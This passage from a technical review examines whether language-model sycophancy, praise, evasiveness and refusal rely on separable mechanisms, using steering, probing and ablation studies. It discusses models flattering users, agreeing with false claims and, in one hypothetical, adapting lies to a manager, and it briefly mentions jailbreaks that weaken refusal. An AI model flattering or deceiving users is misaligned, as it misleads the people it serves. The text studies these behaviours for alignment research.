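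They then compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen3-30B, sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30 onwards. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The early layers seem to represent agreement in the same way whether or not the user is right. In LLaMA-3.3-70B, a classifier using early layers rarely confused either kind of agreement with disagreement, but it recognised only 58 percent of sycophantic agreement and 49 percent of genuine agreement. With late layers, it recognised 93 and 94 percent.

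For the steering experiments, Vennemeyer and colleagues defined a selectivity ratio for each layer:

selectivity = change in the target behaviour / largest change in another behaviour

Both changes are in percentage points, and any cross-effect below 1 point counts as 1 so that a tiny denominator cannot inflate the ratio. A layer is selective if the target changes by at least 3 points and the ratio is at least 3. The changes below are averages across layers:

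| Model | Steered behaviour | Target effect | Largest cross-effect | Share of layers that are selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
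| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 0.28 |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 0.63 |

In every row, the target changed much more than anything else, but the cross-effects were not always small. Steering praise in LLaMA-3.1-8B changed one of the agreement behaviours by 7.89 points on average, which is more than sycophantic agreement changed when it was itself steered. The criterion allows this, since a layer where the target changes by 60 points and another behaviour by 20 still counts as selective. A researcher would need an equivalence test to claim that the other behaviour stayed the same.

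In most rows, fewer than half of the layers were selective, but one selective layer is enough to show that the behaviours can be changed separately. However, the best of dozens of layers may look selective by chance, so it needs a second test on new prompts. The averages in the table avoid this problem because they include every layer.

The praise score is also narrower than it sounds. The researchers made the model complete "you are" with an adjective and had a classifier label the result negative, neutral or positive. The score measures how flattering the model is when it has to describe the user, which may differ from how often it volunteers praise.

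### How one tendency to agree could produce the same result

Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with all the correct claims and almost none of the false ones. Genuine agreement could therefore only fall and sycophantic agreement could only rise, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered them in those directions. Floor and ceiling effects could have hidden any effect that steering one behaviour had on the other.

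Suppose a single tendency to agree, a, controls both behaviours:

| | a = −4 | a = 0 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct claims, σ(a + 5) | 73% | 99% | 100% |
| Agreement with false claims, σ(a − 5) | 0% | 1% | 27% |

Raising a from 0 to 4 increases sycophantic agreement by 26 points and genuine agreement by less than 1. Lowering it to −4 reduces genuine agreement by 26 points and sycophantic agreement by less than 1. Both interventions are highly selective by the paper's criterion, although they change the same quantity in opposite directions.

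Other traits have the same problem. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality steering, reports that models were already close to the maximum for dependability before steering, while self-interest barely rose even under strong steering.

A harder test by Vennemeyer and colleagues is more informative here, because sycophantic agreement started near 50 percent. It used 2,451 questions based on common misconceptions, without the knowledge filter. The effects were much smaller, even at a steering strength of 32 instead of the earlier 4:

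| Steering | Agreed with a false claim | Agreed with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Away from genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |

Steering towards sycophantic agreement produced more agreement with false claims than steering towards genuine agreement did (52.7 against 50.7 percent), and less agreement with true ones (6.3 against 9.1 percent). A single tendency to agree cannot produce this pattern, the DD2 crossover, if it raises both rates. However, if each rate is based on all 2,451 responses and the errors are independent, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the 2.0-point difference and about 0.8 points for the 2.8-point difference. Only the second difference is then clearly larger than chance would explain, although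 comparing the responses question by question might make the first more precise.

There is better evidence that researchers can change praise without changing agreement. On the same questions, steering praise changed neither agreement rate by more than 0.2 points. The reported selectivity of 14.3 implies that praise changed by about 14 points. Agreement with false claims could have risen or fallen substantially.

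Evidence for the reverse is weaker. In SYCON-Bench, where a user keeps pressing a false assumption for several turns, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns earlier for genuine agreement. Both vectors made the model change its position more often, by similar amounts (0.14 more changes per conversation for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement). Neither changed the praise rate (0.00). We would expect this if the behaviours were separate, but also if the model hardly ever praised anyone in these conversations.

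### What the angle between two directions can show

Finding that two directions are nearly at right angles is weak evidence that they reflect independent mechanisms, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 at 4,096 dimensions. Two vectors of pure noise would therefore pass a test for near-orthogonality. A similarity of 0.2 looks low, but it is far larger than random directions would typically produce at that size.

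Noise in the vectors also lowers their similarity, much as unreliable tests lower a correlation. In LLaMA-3.3-70B, Vennemeyer and colleagues found a similarity of 0.68 between two vectors for the same behaviour, one from arithmetic and the other from factual claims. That figure is a better benchmark than 1 for judging whether vectors for two behaviours differ.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.07 is too large to dismiss as noise, but it has an explanation that doesn't involve a separate mechanism for sycophantic agreement. Suppose the model represents agreement along a direction **a** and the correctness of the answer along a direction **t**, at right angles to **a**. The activations for the four kinds of answer then contain:

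- genuine agreement: **a** + **t**
- sycophantic agreement: **a** − **t**
- correct disagreement: −**a** + **t**
- incorrect disagreement: −**a** − **t**

With equal numbers of each, subtracting the average of the other three kinds gives a vector along **a** + **t** for genuine agreement and along **a** − **t** for sycophantic agreement. Their cosine similarity is

(|**a**|² − |**t**|²) / (|**a**|² + |**t**|²)

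The similarity is 0.99 if **t** is 7 percent as long as **a**, and 0.07 if it is 93 percent as long. A stronger representation of correctness in the model's middle layers would therefore be enough to make the two directions diverge. Such a shared signal is plausible because Pandey found that the same attention heads signal a wrong statement with or without pressure from a user.

These two shared quantities could also explain the selective steering. Adding **a** − **t** pushes the model towards agreeing and towards being wrong. Both pushes favour repeating a user's false claim, but they oppose each other when the claim is true, so genuine agreement changes little. Sycophantic and genuine agreement could then be steered separately even though both depend on the same two quantities. One way to test this is to compute **a** and **t** directly and see whether combinations of them reproduce the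 steering results.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for one behaviour from the activations. This reduced detection of that behaviour to roughly chance and, in later layers, left the other behaviours detectable. They could still steer each behaviour selectively after removing the directions for the other two. But these results add little to what the angles already show. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, removing one leaves √(1 − 0.2²), or 98 percent, of the other's length. In the example with **a** and **t**, if the two had equal length, removing **a** + **t** would leave **a** − **t** intact.

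The angle between the two vectors depends on the example texts as well as on the model. Suppose a model represents warmth and sycophancy as directions of equal length at right angles. If 80 percent of the warm example texts are sycophantic but only 20 percent of the cold ones are, the warmth vector includes 0.6 times the sycophancy direction. If the sycophancy vector likewise includes 0.6 times the warmth direction, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.88. Texts that vary the traits independently would give a similarity of 0 in the same model.

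*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports a case of this difficulty. Its example texts for sycophancy and warmth were each meant to show one trait, but many seemed to show both, and hardly any were warm without being sycophantic. Separating the vectors mathematically made the results clearer but could not supply the missing examples. Vennemeyer's templates avoid this problem by design, but the resulting texts are unlike ordinary conversation, where praise and agreement may well go together.

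Vectors that point in different directions can also have similar effects on behaviour. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusing to help with crimes and declining questions that lack information. Typical similarities between directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to right angles. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportions. The choice of direction had more effect on how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification. The refusal rates may have been similar partly because the reported steering was strong enough to bring them close to their maximum.

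Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain how different steering vectors can have the same effect. For small changes, steering shifts the model's output scores by an amount roughly proportional to Jv, where v is the steering vector and the matrix J describes how the later layers respond. Adding any vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 changes the direction of v but not its effect. They also computed vectors for five traits by two different methods. The two vectors for each trait had similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects on the trait differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that both did very little would also have similar effects, so this result is convincing only where each vector clearly changes the trait.

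### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Baez and colleagues present double dissociation as the gold standard for showing that two processes are distinct, and apply it to two kinds of sycophantic agreement. In their conversations, the user makes a false claim or expresses a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or takes a more neutral position. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's not correct." They count the model's next response as factual sycophancy if it accepts the false claim, and as opinion sycophancy if it adopts the user's opinion.

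Probes trained on factual sycophancy transferred well to opinion sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B and poorly in Llama-3.1-8B. When a probe trained on opinion sycophancy was tested on factual sycophancy, its score fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in Gemma and from 0.92 to 0.70 in Llama.

A probe reads activations without changing the model, so its failure to transfer from one behaviour to the other does not show a double dissociation. In Llama, a probe trained on both kinds of sycophancy scored 0.92 on each, so a single direction could detect both. That direction might represent something they share, or it might just combine two separate directions.

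The probes may have detected the wording of the replies. A classifier that used only the text of the replies scored 0.97 for factual sycophancy and 0.91 for opinion sycophancy in Gemma, nearly as high as the probes. Both of the paper's examples of sycophantic replies from Gemma include a statement that the user is right to object. The two other example replies from Gemma both begin "Okay, I understand you disagree." The shared direction in Gemma could therefore partly represent a tendency to concede in certain words.

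Steering is a better test of dissociation. For each model, Baez and colleagues chose the layer where a vector had the largest effect on its own kind of sycophancy, then varied the steering strength. The table shows how far each sycophancy rate moved, in percentage points:

| Model | Vector | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 68 | 82 |
| | Opinion | 64 | 80 |
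| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 22 | 19 |
| | Opinion | 11 | 59 |

In Gemma, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 and nearly the same effects, so there is no sign of a dissociation. But the unsteered model gave in more often on facts (74 percent) than on opinions (26 percent), excluding unclear replies. The two behaviours can evidently occur at very different rates and still respond to the same intervention.

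In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector mainly affected opinion sycophancy, but the factual vector changed opinion sycophancy almost as much as factual sycophancy, so the result is close to a single dissociation rather than a double one. This assumes that the paper labels its transfer figures by the behaviour measured, as its text suggests. If the labels refer to the vector instead, the factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 11, while the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 19. Each vector would then affect its own behaviour more, but still change the other.

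With either labelling, the factual and opinion vectors each moved their own kind of sycophancy further than the other vector did. That counts against the idea that both behaviours depend on a single quantity and differ only in how sensitive they are to it. It doesn't quite rule that out, because the table gives the total range of movement, and one vector might have pushed the quantity further up from its starting point while the other pushed it further down.

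The contrast between the models could also depend on the choice of layer. The researchers steered Gemma at layer 18 of 48 and Llama at layer 10 of 32, and in Vennemeyer's experiments the similarity of two directions varied greatly from layer to layer. Comparing the models across all their layers would show whether the two kinds of sycophancy are more separate in Llama than in Gemma.

Baez and colleagues also found that two separate vectors reduced sycophancy in Llama more than one combined vector. With the combined vector, the lowest rates they could reach without making too many replies unclear were 11 percent for factual sycophancy and 14 percent for opinion sycophancy. With separate vectors, they reached 9 and 7 percent. Some improvement is expected because two adjustable strengths allow more combinations than one.

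### Harmfulness and refusal

A one-way dissociation can still be informative when one process feeds into another. For example, if a model refuses requests because it judges them harmful, changing the judgement should also change the refusals, but it should be possible to change the refusals without changing the judgement.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests.

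To separate the two effects, they added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so a model that judged it harmful had to give an answer that sounds like acceptance, the reverse of the usual pattern. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

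The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence, because a general push towards refusing would not produce it. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because the correct answer was already "No" and a push towards refusing could make that word more likely regardless of the model's judgement.

Other results support treating refusal and harmfulness as separate signals. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. When Zhao and colleagues used this signal in Qwen2 to detect harmful requests, it correctly classified 75 percent of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model built for that purpose.

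The equivalent for sycophancy would be to test whether the model can give in to a user while its own assessment of the claim stays the same. If it can, an intervention that stopped the agreement without changing the assessment would have acted on a step after the assessment.

### Sycophancy as a blend of other traits

Sycophancy may have no direction of its own and may instead be a combination of more basic traits. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose this using HEXACO, a model of human personality with six main traits. One of their suggested recipes, written with steering vectors, is

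sycophancy ≈ flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness

They predict that adding this combination will make a model agree more, especially with emotional statements, and that subtracting it will produce more polite disagreement. They expect another combination, high social self-esteem and patience with low modesty, to produce strategic flattery. If several combinations have the predicted effects, sycophancy could be one label for behaviours with different causes.

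The evidence so far consists of cosine similarities in four small models. The sycophancy vector was most similar to the one for extraversion and had little or no similarity to those for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It was also noticeably similar to honesty-humility, which Jain and colleagues attribute to modesty. That fits badly with their recipe for strategic flattery, which subtracts modesty, and with HEXACO's description of people low in honesty-humility as flatterers. Jain and colleagues planned steering experiments for a later version of their paper.

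Cosine similarities alone can't show how much of sycophancy the traits account for. If the trait directions were at right angles to one another, the squared similarities would add up to the share of the sycophancy vector's squared length that lies along those directions. Similarities of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, would account for 34 percent (0.25 + 0.09) and leave 66 percent unexplained.

In practice, trait directions overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) compared vectors for the Big Five personality traits and found similarities of 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. Adding the squares would therefore count some of the overlap twice. Forcing the directions to be at right angles removed the overlap but made steering much less effective, so the shared part seems to contribute to the steering effect.

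A direct test would be to split the sycophancy vector into the part that the traits can reproduce and the remainder, then steer with each. If the first part changed sycophancy and the remainder had no effect, it would be accurate to describe sycophancy as a blend of those traits. Even then, it could be possible to change sycophancy and evasiveness separately, because they might be different blends of the same traits.

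### Side effects across many behaviours

A selective effect is more surprising if steering one behaviour often changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens for 67 behaviours in three models. They steered each model towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths low enough to keep replies coherent. A judge model then rated every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

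Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs tested had a significant cross-effect, depending on the model. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the judge's scale, while random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007. If the two directions of influence were independent, 25 to 45 percent of pairs would have no significant cross-effect either way. Each of these pairs would count as a double dissociation by a lax standard, provided both behaviours can be steered, so finding one for sycophancy and evasiveness would not be remarkable in itself. Some of these pairs may also have real cross-effects that the study missed, since the smallest effect it could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points.

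Low cosine similarity was a poor guide to which pairs would be independent. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23 percent of the variation in how much steering one behaviour changed another. Similarity to the refusal direction, which some researchers use as a safety check, did not correlate positively with the effect on refusal.

Similarity fails partly because it is the same in both directions, while cross-effects often differ by direction. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like this. Each of these pairs is a reversed association, so no single quantity with monotonic effects on both behaviours can explain it.

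About 64 percent of the variance in the cross-effects lay along one dimension, from short, blunt replies to long ones with more initiative and explanation. An intervention aimed at sycophancy could therefore reduce evasiveness just by making the model elaborate more. Controlling for the number of words would not be enough, because length explained at most 19 percent of the cross-effects.

Side effects also depend on how researchers compute the vector. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared two methods for reducing one type of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. One method also reduced a second type, while the other increased it. If steering against sycophancy makes a model more evasive, a different vector might still reduce sycophancy without this side effect. Researchers therefore need to try several vectors before concluding that the two behaviours cannot be separated.

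## Removing parts of a model and comparing what is lost

Ablation resembles brain damage more closely than steering does, because it removes part of the model instead of adding a signal. The ablation studies that most resemble neuropsychology compare abilities, such as grammar and arithmetic, rather than propensities.

These studies are necessary because a model can represent two tasks separately and still use the same ability for both. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2025) found that a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish ordinary language from arithmetic in every layer after the first step of processing. The classifier could also perfectly distinguish sums in digits from the same sums in words, though both presumably draw on much the same ability.

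### Choosing what to remove

A researcher who ablates a neuron replaces its activation with another value. Activations are seldom exactly zero, and a few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Setting one of those to zero can disrupt the model regardless of what the neuron normally does. Using the neuron's average activation over many texts is less disruptive. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, prefer to use the neuron's activation on a different input, since the neuron sometimes takes that value in normal use.

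Testing millions of neurons one at a time would be slow, so researchers often use attribution patching to estimate all their effects at once. It needs pairs of inputs with different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The steps are:

1. Run the model on both inputs and record each neuron's activation.
2. Calculate the gradient for each neuron, which is how much a small increase in its activation would raise the model's preference for "are" over "is".
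3. Multiply the difference in activation by the gradient.

score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.4. Swapping in the activation for "key" should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.4. If another neuron responds to the plural just as strongly but has no influence on the verb, its gradient and score are both zero.

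The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change, so it can be wrong when this isn't true. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by calculating gradients at several points between the two inputs. Ablating the highest-scoring neurons then shows whether they matter as much as estimated.

### Four kinds of ability in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain. For each task, the study selected the top-scoring 0.1 percent of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

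The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 1,000 neurons, that would mean about 229 shared neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share only about one neuron, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

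Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task and ablated them while the model did another. They set the neurons to the values they would have had if the second task's question had called for the other answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The average losses in each domain were:

| Domain | Own neurons ablated, same domain tested | Own neurons ablated, other domains tested | Other domains' neurons ablated, this domain tested |
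|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language dissociates clearly from the other domains in both directions. The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker, and neither of its comparisons was statistically significant. The overall figure of 25.9 points also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which had 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight would lower the figure to about 19 points.

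The size of the losses depends on the type of ablation. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping in activations from a question with the opposite answer lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while average activations lowered it by 8.0 and zeros by 6.2. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places ablations on a scale where 1 leaves a signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. The first method probably comes closer to inverting the signal than to removing it. The domains still dissociated with the other two methods, whose smaller losses are a better guide to how much the model needs these neurons.

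Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, which could make their neurons overlap. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, these groups scored at most 0.39, compared with 0.78 for groups based on shared neurons.

They also tested GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but answered both versions of a reasoning question correctly only 3 to 9 percent of the time, mostly because it gave the same answer to both. Its neurons separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the separation depends on the model being able to do the tasks. However, GPT-2 differs from the other models in many ways, and testing it does not rule out an effect of prompt layout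 in more capable models. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social ones share a layout with two worked examples, so some of the shared neurons may respond to the layout.

Han and colleagues showed the dissociation in ordinary text by asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they ablated its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Ablating its physical reasoning neurons had the opposite effect. They ablated the top 5 percent of neurons for this demonstration. Ablating that many was less selective in the main tests, where it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

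### Few shared connections but some shared function

Hanna and colleagues found less clear-cut results in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared formal language skills, such as making verbs agree with subjects, with functional ones, such as recalling capital cities or tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85 percent of the model's performance when they corrupt everything else. Unlike ablation, which tests whether the model needs a component, this method tests whether the circuit is enough to maintain that performance.

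If formal skills had their own system, their circuits should overlap a lot with one another and very little with the functional circuits. The median overlap was 15 percent between two formal tasks, 11 percent between two functional tasks, and 11 percent between a formal task and a functional one, so by this measure the formal tasks hardly formed a group.

A second measure gave more support to the distinction. Hanna and colleagues ran each task using only another task's circuit and calculated

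faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted model's score) / (full model's score − corrupted model's score)

When a circuit from one task was used on another, its median faithfulness was 0.11 if both tasks were formal and 0.14 if both were functional, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for the two mixed combinations. The formal tasks also grouped together, separately from the functional ones. But a faithfulness of 0.11 means the circuit recovered only 11 percent of the full model's performance, so even the circuits for two formal tasks were poor substitutes for each other.

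The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits might share only a tenth of their connections, but those could be the most important ones. The choice of components also helps explain why Han and colleagues found a sharper separation. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05 percent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 percent. A study that examines only the most important neurons for each task will therefore tend to find more specialisation than one that includes everything the task needs.

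### Artificial aphasias

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage. Speech is typically halting and fragmented in Broca's aphasia, and fluent but hard to make sense of in Wernicke's aphasia. Several research groups have tried to produce similar impairments in language models, and some report that damaged models reproduce the human types.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested this comparison by looking at individual symptoms. They set random shares of the weights to zero in different parts of five models with about a billion parameters each. An AI judge checked 112,426 of the resulting outputs for symptoms of aphasia, along with 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia.

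Some damaged models resembled one type of human aphasia more than another, but their symptoms were otherwise very different from people's. The meaning was unclear in 45.2 percent of the human samples and 14.4 percent of the model outputs. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2 percent of the human samples and only 0.3 percent of the outputs. Models got stuck repeating themselves much more often (43.4 against 10.9 percent). Symptoms also tended to occur together in people, which is how clinicians recognise a type of aphasia. In a smaller set of texts labelled by experts, 33 pairs of symptoms had a correlation above 0.2 in people, but only three did in models.

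A single sycophancy score could hide similar differences between ablations. For example, one ablation might halve the score by removing flattery, and another might halve it by removing agreement with errors.

A lesion can also look specific only because researchers searched for one that did. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal made a model tell a story or explain a recipe in the style of a particular aphasia. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. On new prompts, the damaged models' language was still impaired, but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The sets for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia also overlapped, with a median of 54 percent of the heads in the smaller set appearing in the other.

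The same study shows why random controls matter. The researchers tried to reverse each lesion by removing the activation direction associated with that type of aphasia. This stopped the aphasia-like speech in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random direction stopped it in 50 or 51, so the result is not strong evidence that the direction was specific. Nearly all the answers counted as repaired were scrambled text rather than normal speech.

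### When other parts compensate

Removing one part of a larger model may have no visible effect. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms when they ablated a single layer's components in a model with 7 billion parameters. Those components may still have had a role, because later parts of a model can compensate for the damage.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) traced this response in a small model, Pythia-410M, as researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. With each removal, the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the copying of earlier words suppressed it less.

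The rest of a model can compensate almost completely for the parts removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five heads most involved in continuing a repeated passage of text eliminated between 3.6 percent (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7 percent of the benefit that models normally get from repetition. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a much larger group of heads eliminated 97.1 percent of the benefit, while removing an equally large group chosen from the other heads eliminated 2.9 percent. But the first group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so it is not a small specialised part.

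Compensation by other components could create a false dissociation between sycophancy and evasiveness. Suppose one component adds 4 points to the model's internal score for agreeing with the user and 4 points to its score for dodging. If a backup component restores 3 of the points for agreeing and none for dodging, ablating the first component lowers the agreeing score by 1 point and the dodging score by 4. The ablated component would look like a component for evasiveness, although it contributed equally to both behaviours.

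One way to check is to hold the later components at their pre-ablation values, so that they cannot respond. Another is to look for the backups directly. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) first remove the components known to matter and then measure which others have become more important. They tested this on sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. When they stopped the backup heads from responding, performance after the first ablation fell sharply.

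### Losing an ability without changing a propensity

When a model fails at arithmetic after an ablation, the ablation has evidently removed something the model needed for arithmetic. A change in sycophancy is harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer recognise false claims will agree with more of them even if it has no stronger tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Let k be the share of questions that a model can answer. It agrees with a user's false claim at rate a when it knows better and at rate g when it doesn't. Its overall rate of agreement with false claims is

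k × a + (1 − k) × g

Suppose a model agrees with 10 percent of false claims when it can answer the question and 80 percent when it can't. If it can answer 95 percent of the questions, it agrees with 13.5 percent of false claims overall. An ablation that lowers the share it can answer to 50 percent raises overall agreement to 45 percent, even though the model is no more likely to agree when it can answer. A researcher who had checked the model's knowledge only before the ablation would wrongly conclude that it had become much more sycophantic.

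The check therefore has to be repeated on the ablated model, and one correct answer per question is not enough. If the questions have four options, it will guess a quarter of the unknown answers correctly. Among the questions it gets right, the measured rate of agreement would be 24 percent, up from 11 percent before the ablation. Rewording each question and rearranging its options would exclude most of the lucky guesses.

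Losing other abilities could distort other scores:

- A model that writes garbled text may seem more evasive, because a judge cannot find a clear position in its replies.
- A model that can no longer work out what its manager Amy knows may seem less deceptive, because it cannot adapt its lies to her beliefs.
- A model that can no longer identify the user's opinion may seem less sycophantic.

### Removing the heads that carry a user's opinion

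In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used ablation to study a propensity and included some of these controls. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about science and medicine. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer. The model also had to answer correctly when they swapped the options' letters or contents.

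To find the responsible heads, Chen and colleagues ran each question with and without the user's opinion. They copied one head's output at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the right answer. Some heads in the later layers had a large effect, but they also had a large effect when the user gave no opinion and the only change was which letter marked the right answer. These heads seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give. Some earlier heads had an effect only when the user stated an opinion, and the paper calls these opinion heads.

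Ablating a small set of opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the sycophantic agreement but had little effect on accuracy when the user gave no opinion, so the ablation probably did not work by changing the model's factual knowledge. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads Pandey found to be shared by sycophancy and lying probably reflect truthfulness instead, because Pandey identified them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. Ablating those heads would be more likely to damage the model's ability to recognise a false claim.

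The ablation may still have removed an ability rather than a propensity. If opinion heads carry the user's opinion, a model without them may be unable to defer because it no longer has that information. A researcher could test this by asking the ablated model which answer the user suggested. If the model identifies that answer and still gives the right one itself, that is much better evidence that its tendency to defer has changed.

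The intact model was sycophantic on every question that Chen and colleagues kept, so any disturbance could only lower the rate. The experiment therefore also needs a control that ablates random sets of heads, equal in number and from the same layers, to show how much of the fall came from disturbing borderline answers. Chen and colleagues also decided which heads to remove first by measuring each head's effect on sycophancy and accuracy, so the result would be most convincing on questions not used in that choice.

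Some evidence suggests that two forms of sycophantic agreement use different heads. Of the ten most important early heads, eight were the same whether the user named a letter or described the answer. Only four were the same when the user just objected and asked "Are you sure?" Some heads reduced sycophancy when the user suggested an answer but increased it when the user only expressed doubt. To complete the double dissociation, researchers would need to ablate each set of heads and measure both forms of agreement.

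None of this shows whether evasiveness would change. Chen and colleagues began the model's reply with "I believe the answer is", so it could not avoid choosing an option. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering a few heads reduced sycophancy, but leaves effects on other alignment behaviours for future work. To test whether sycophancy and evasiveness are distinct, researchers would have to let the ablated model reply freely, score both behaviours and count incoherent replies separately.

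Jain and colleagues compared the effects of ablation on three behaviours, all of them types of sycophancy. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and ablated 96 attention heads. For 26 heads, ablation disrupted the model's predictions more when it was agreeing out of warmth than in the other two cases. No head was selective for either of the others, so these are all single dissociations in the same direction. Disrupting the model's predictions also does not necessarily make them less sycophantic.

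The three types mostly used the same heads, even though probes could separate them perfectly. Approval-seeking had the most compact representation, and adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of its effect, but it had no dedicated head. Ablating the most important of the heads specialised for warmth together caused less than 5 percent of the disruption caused by removing the whole layer's contribution.

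## Deciding how strong a claim the evidence supports

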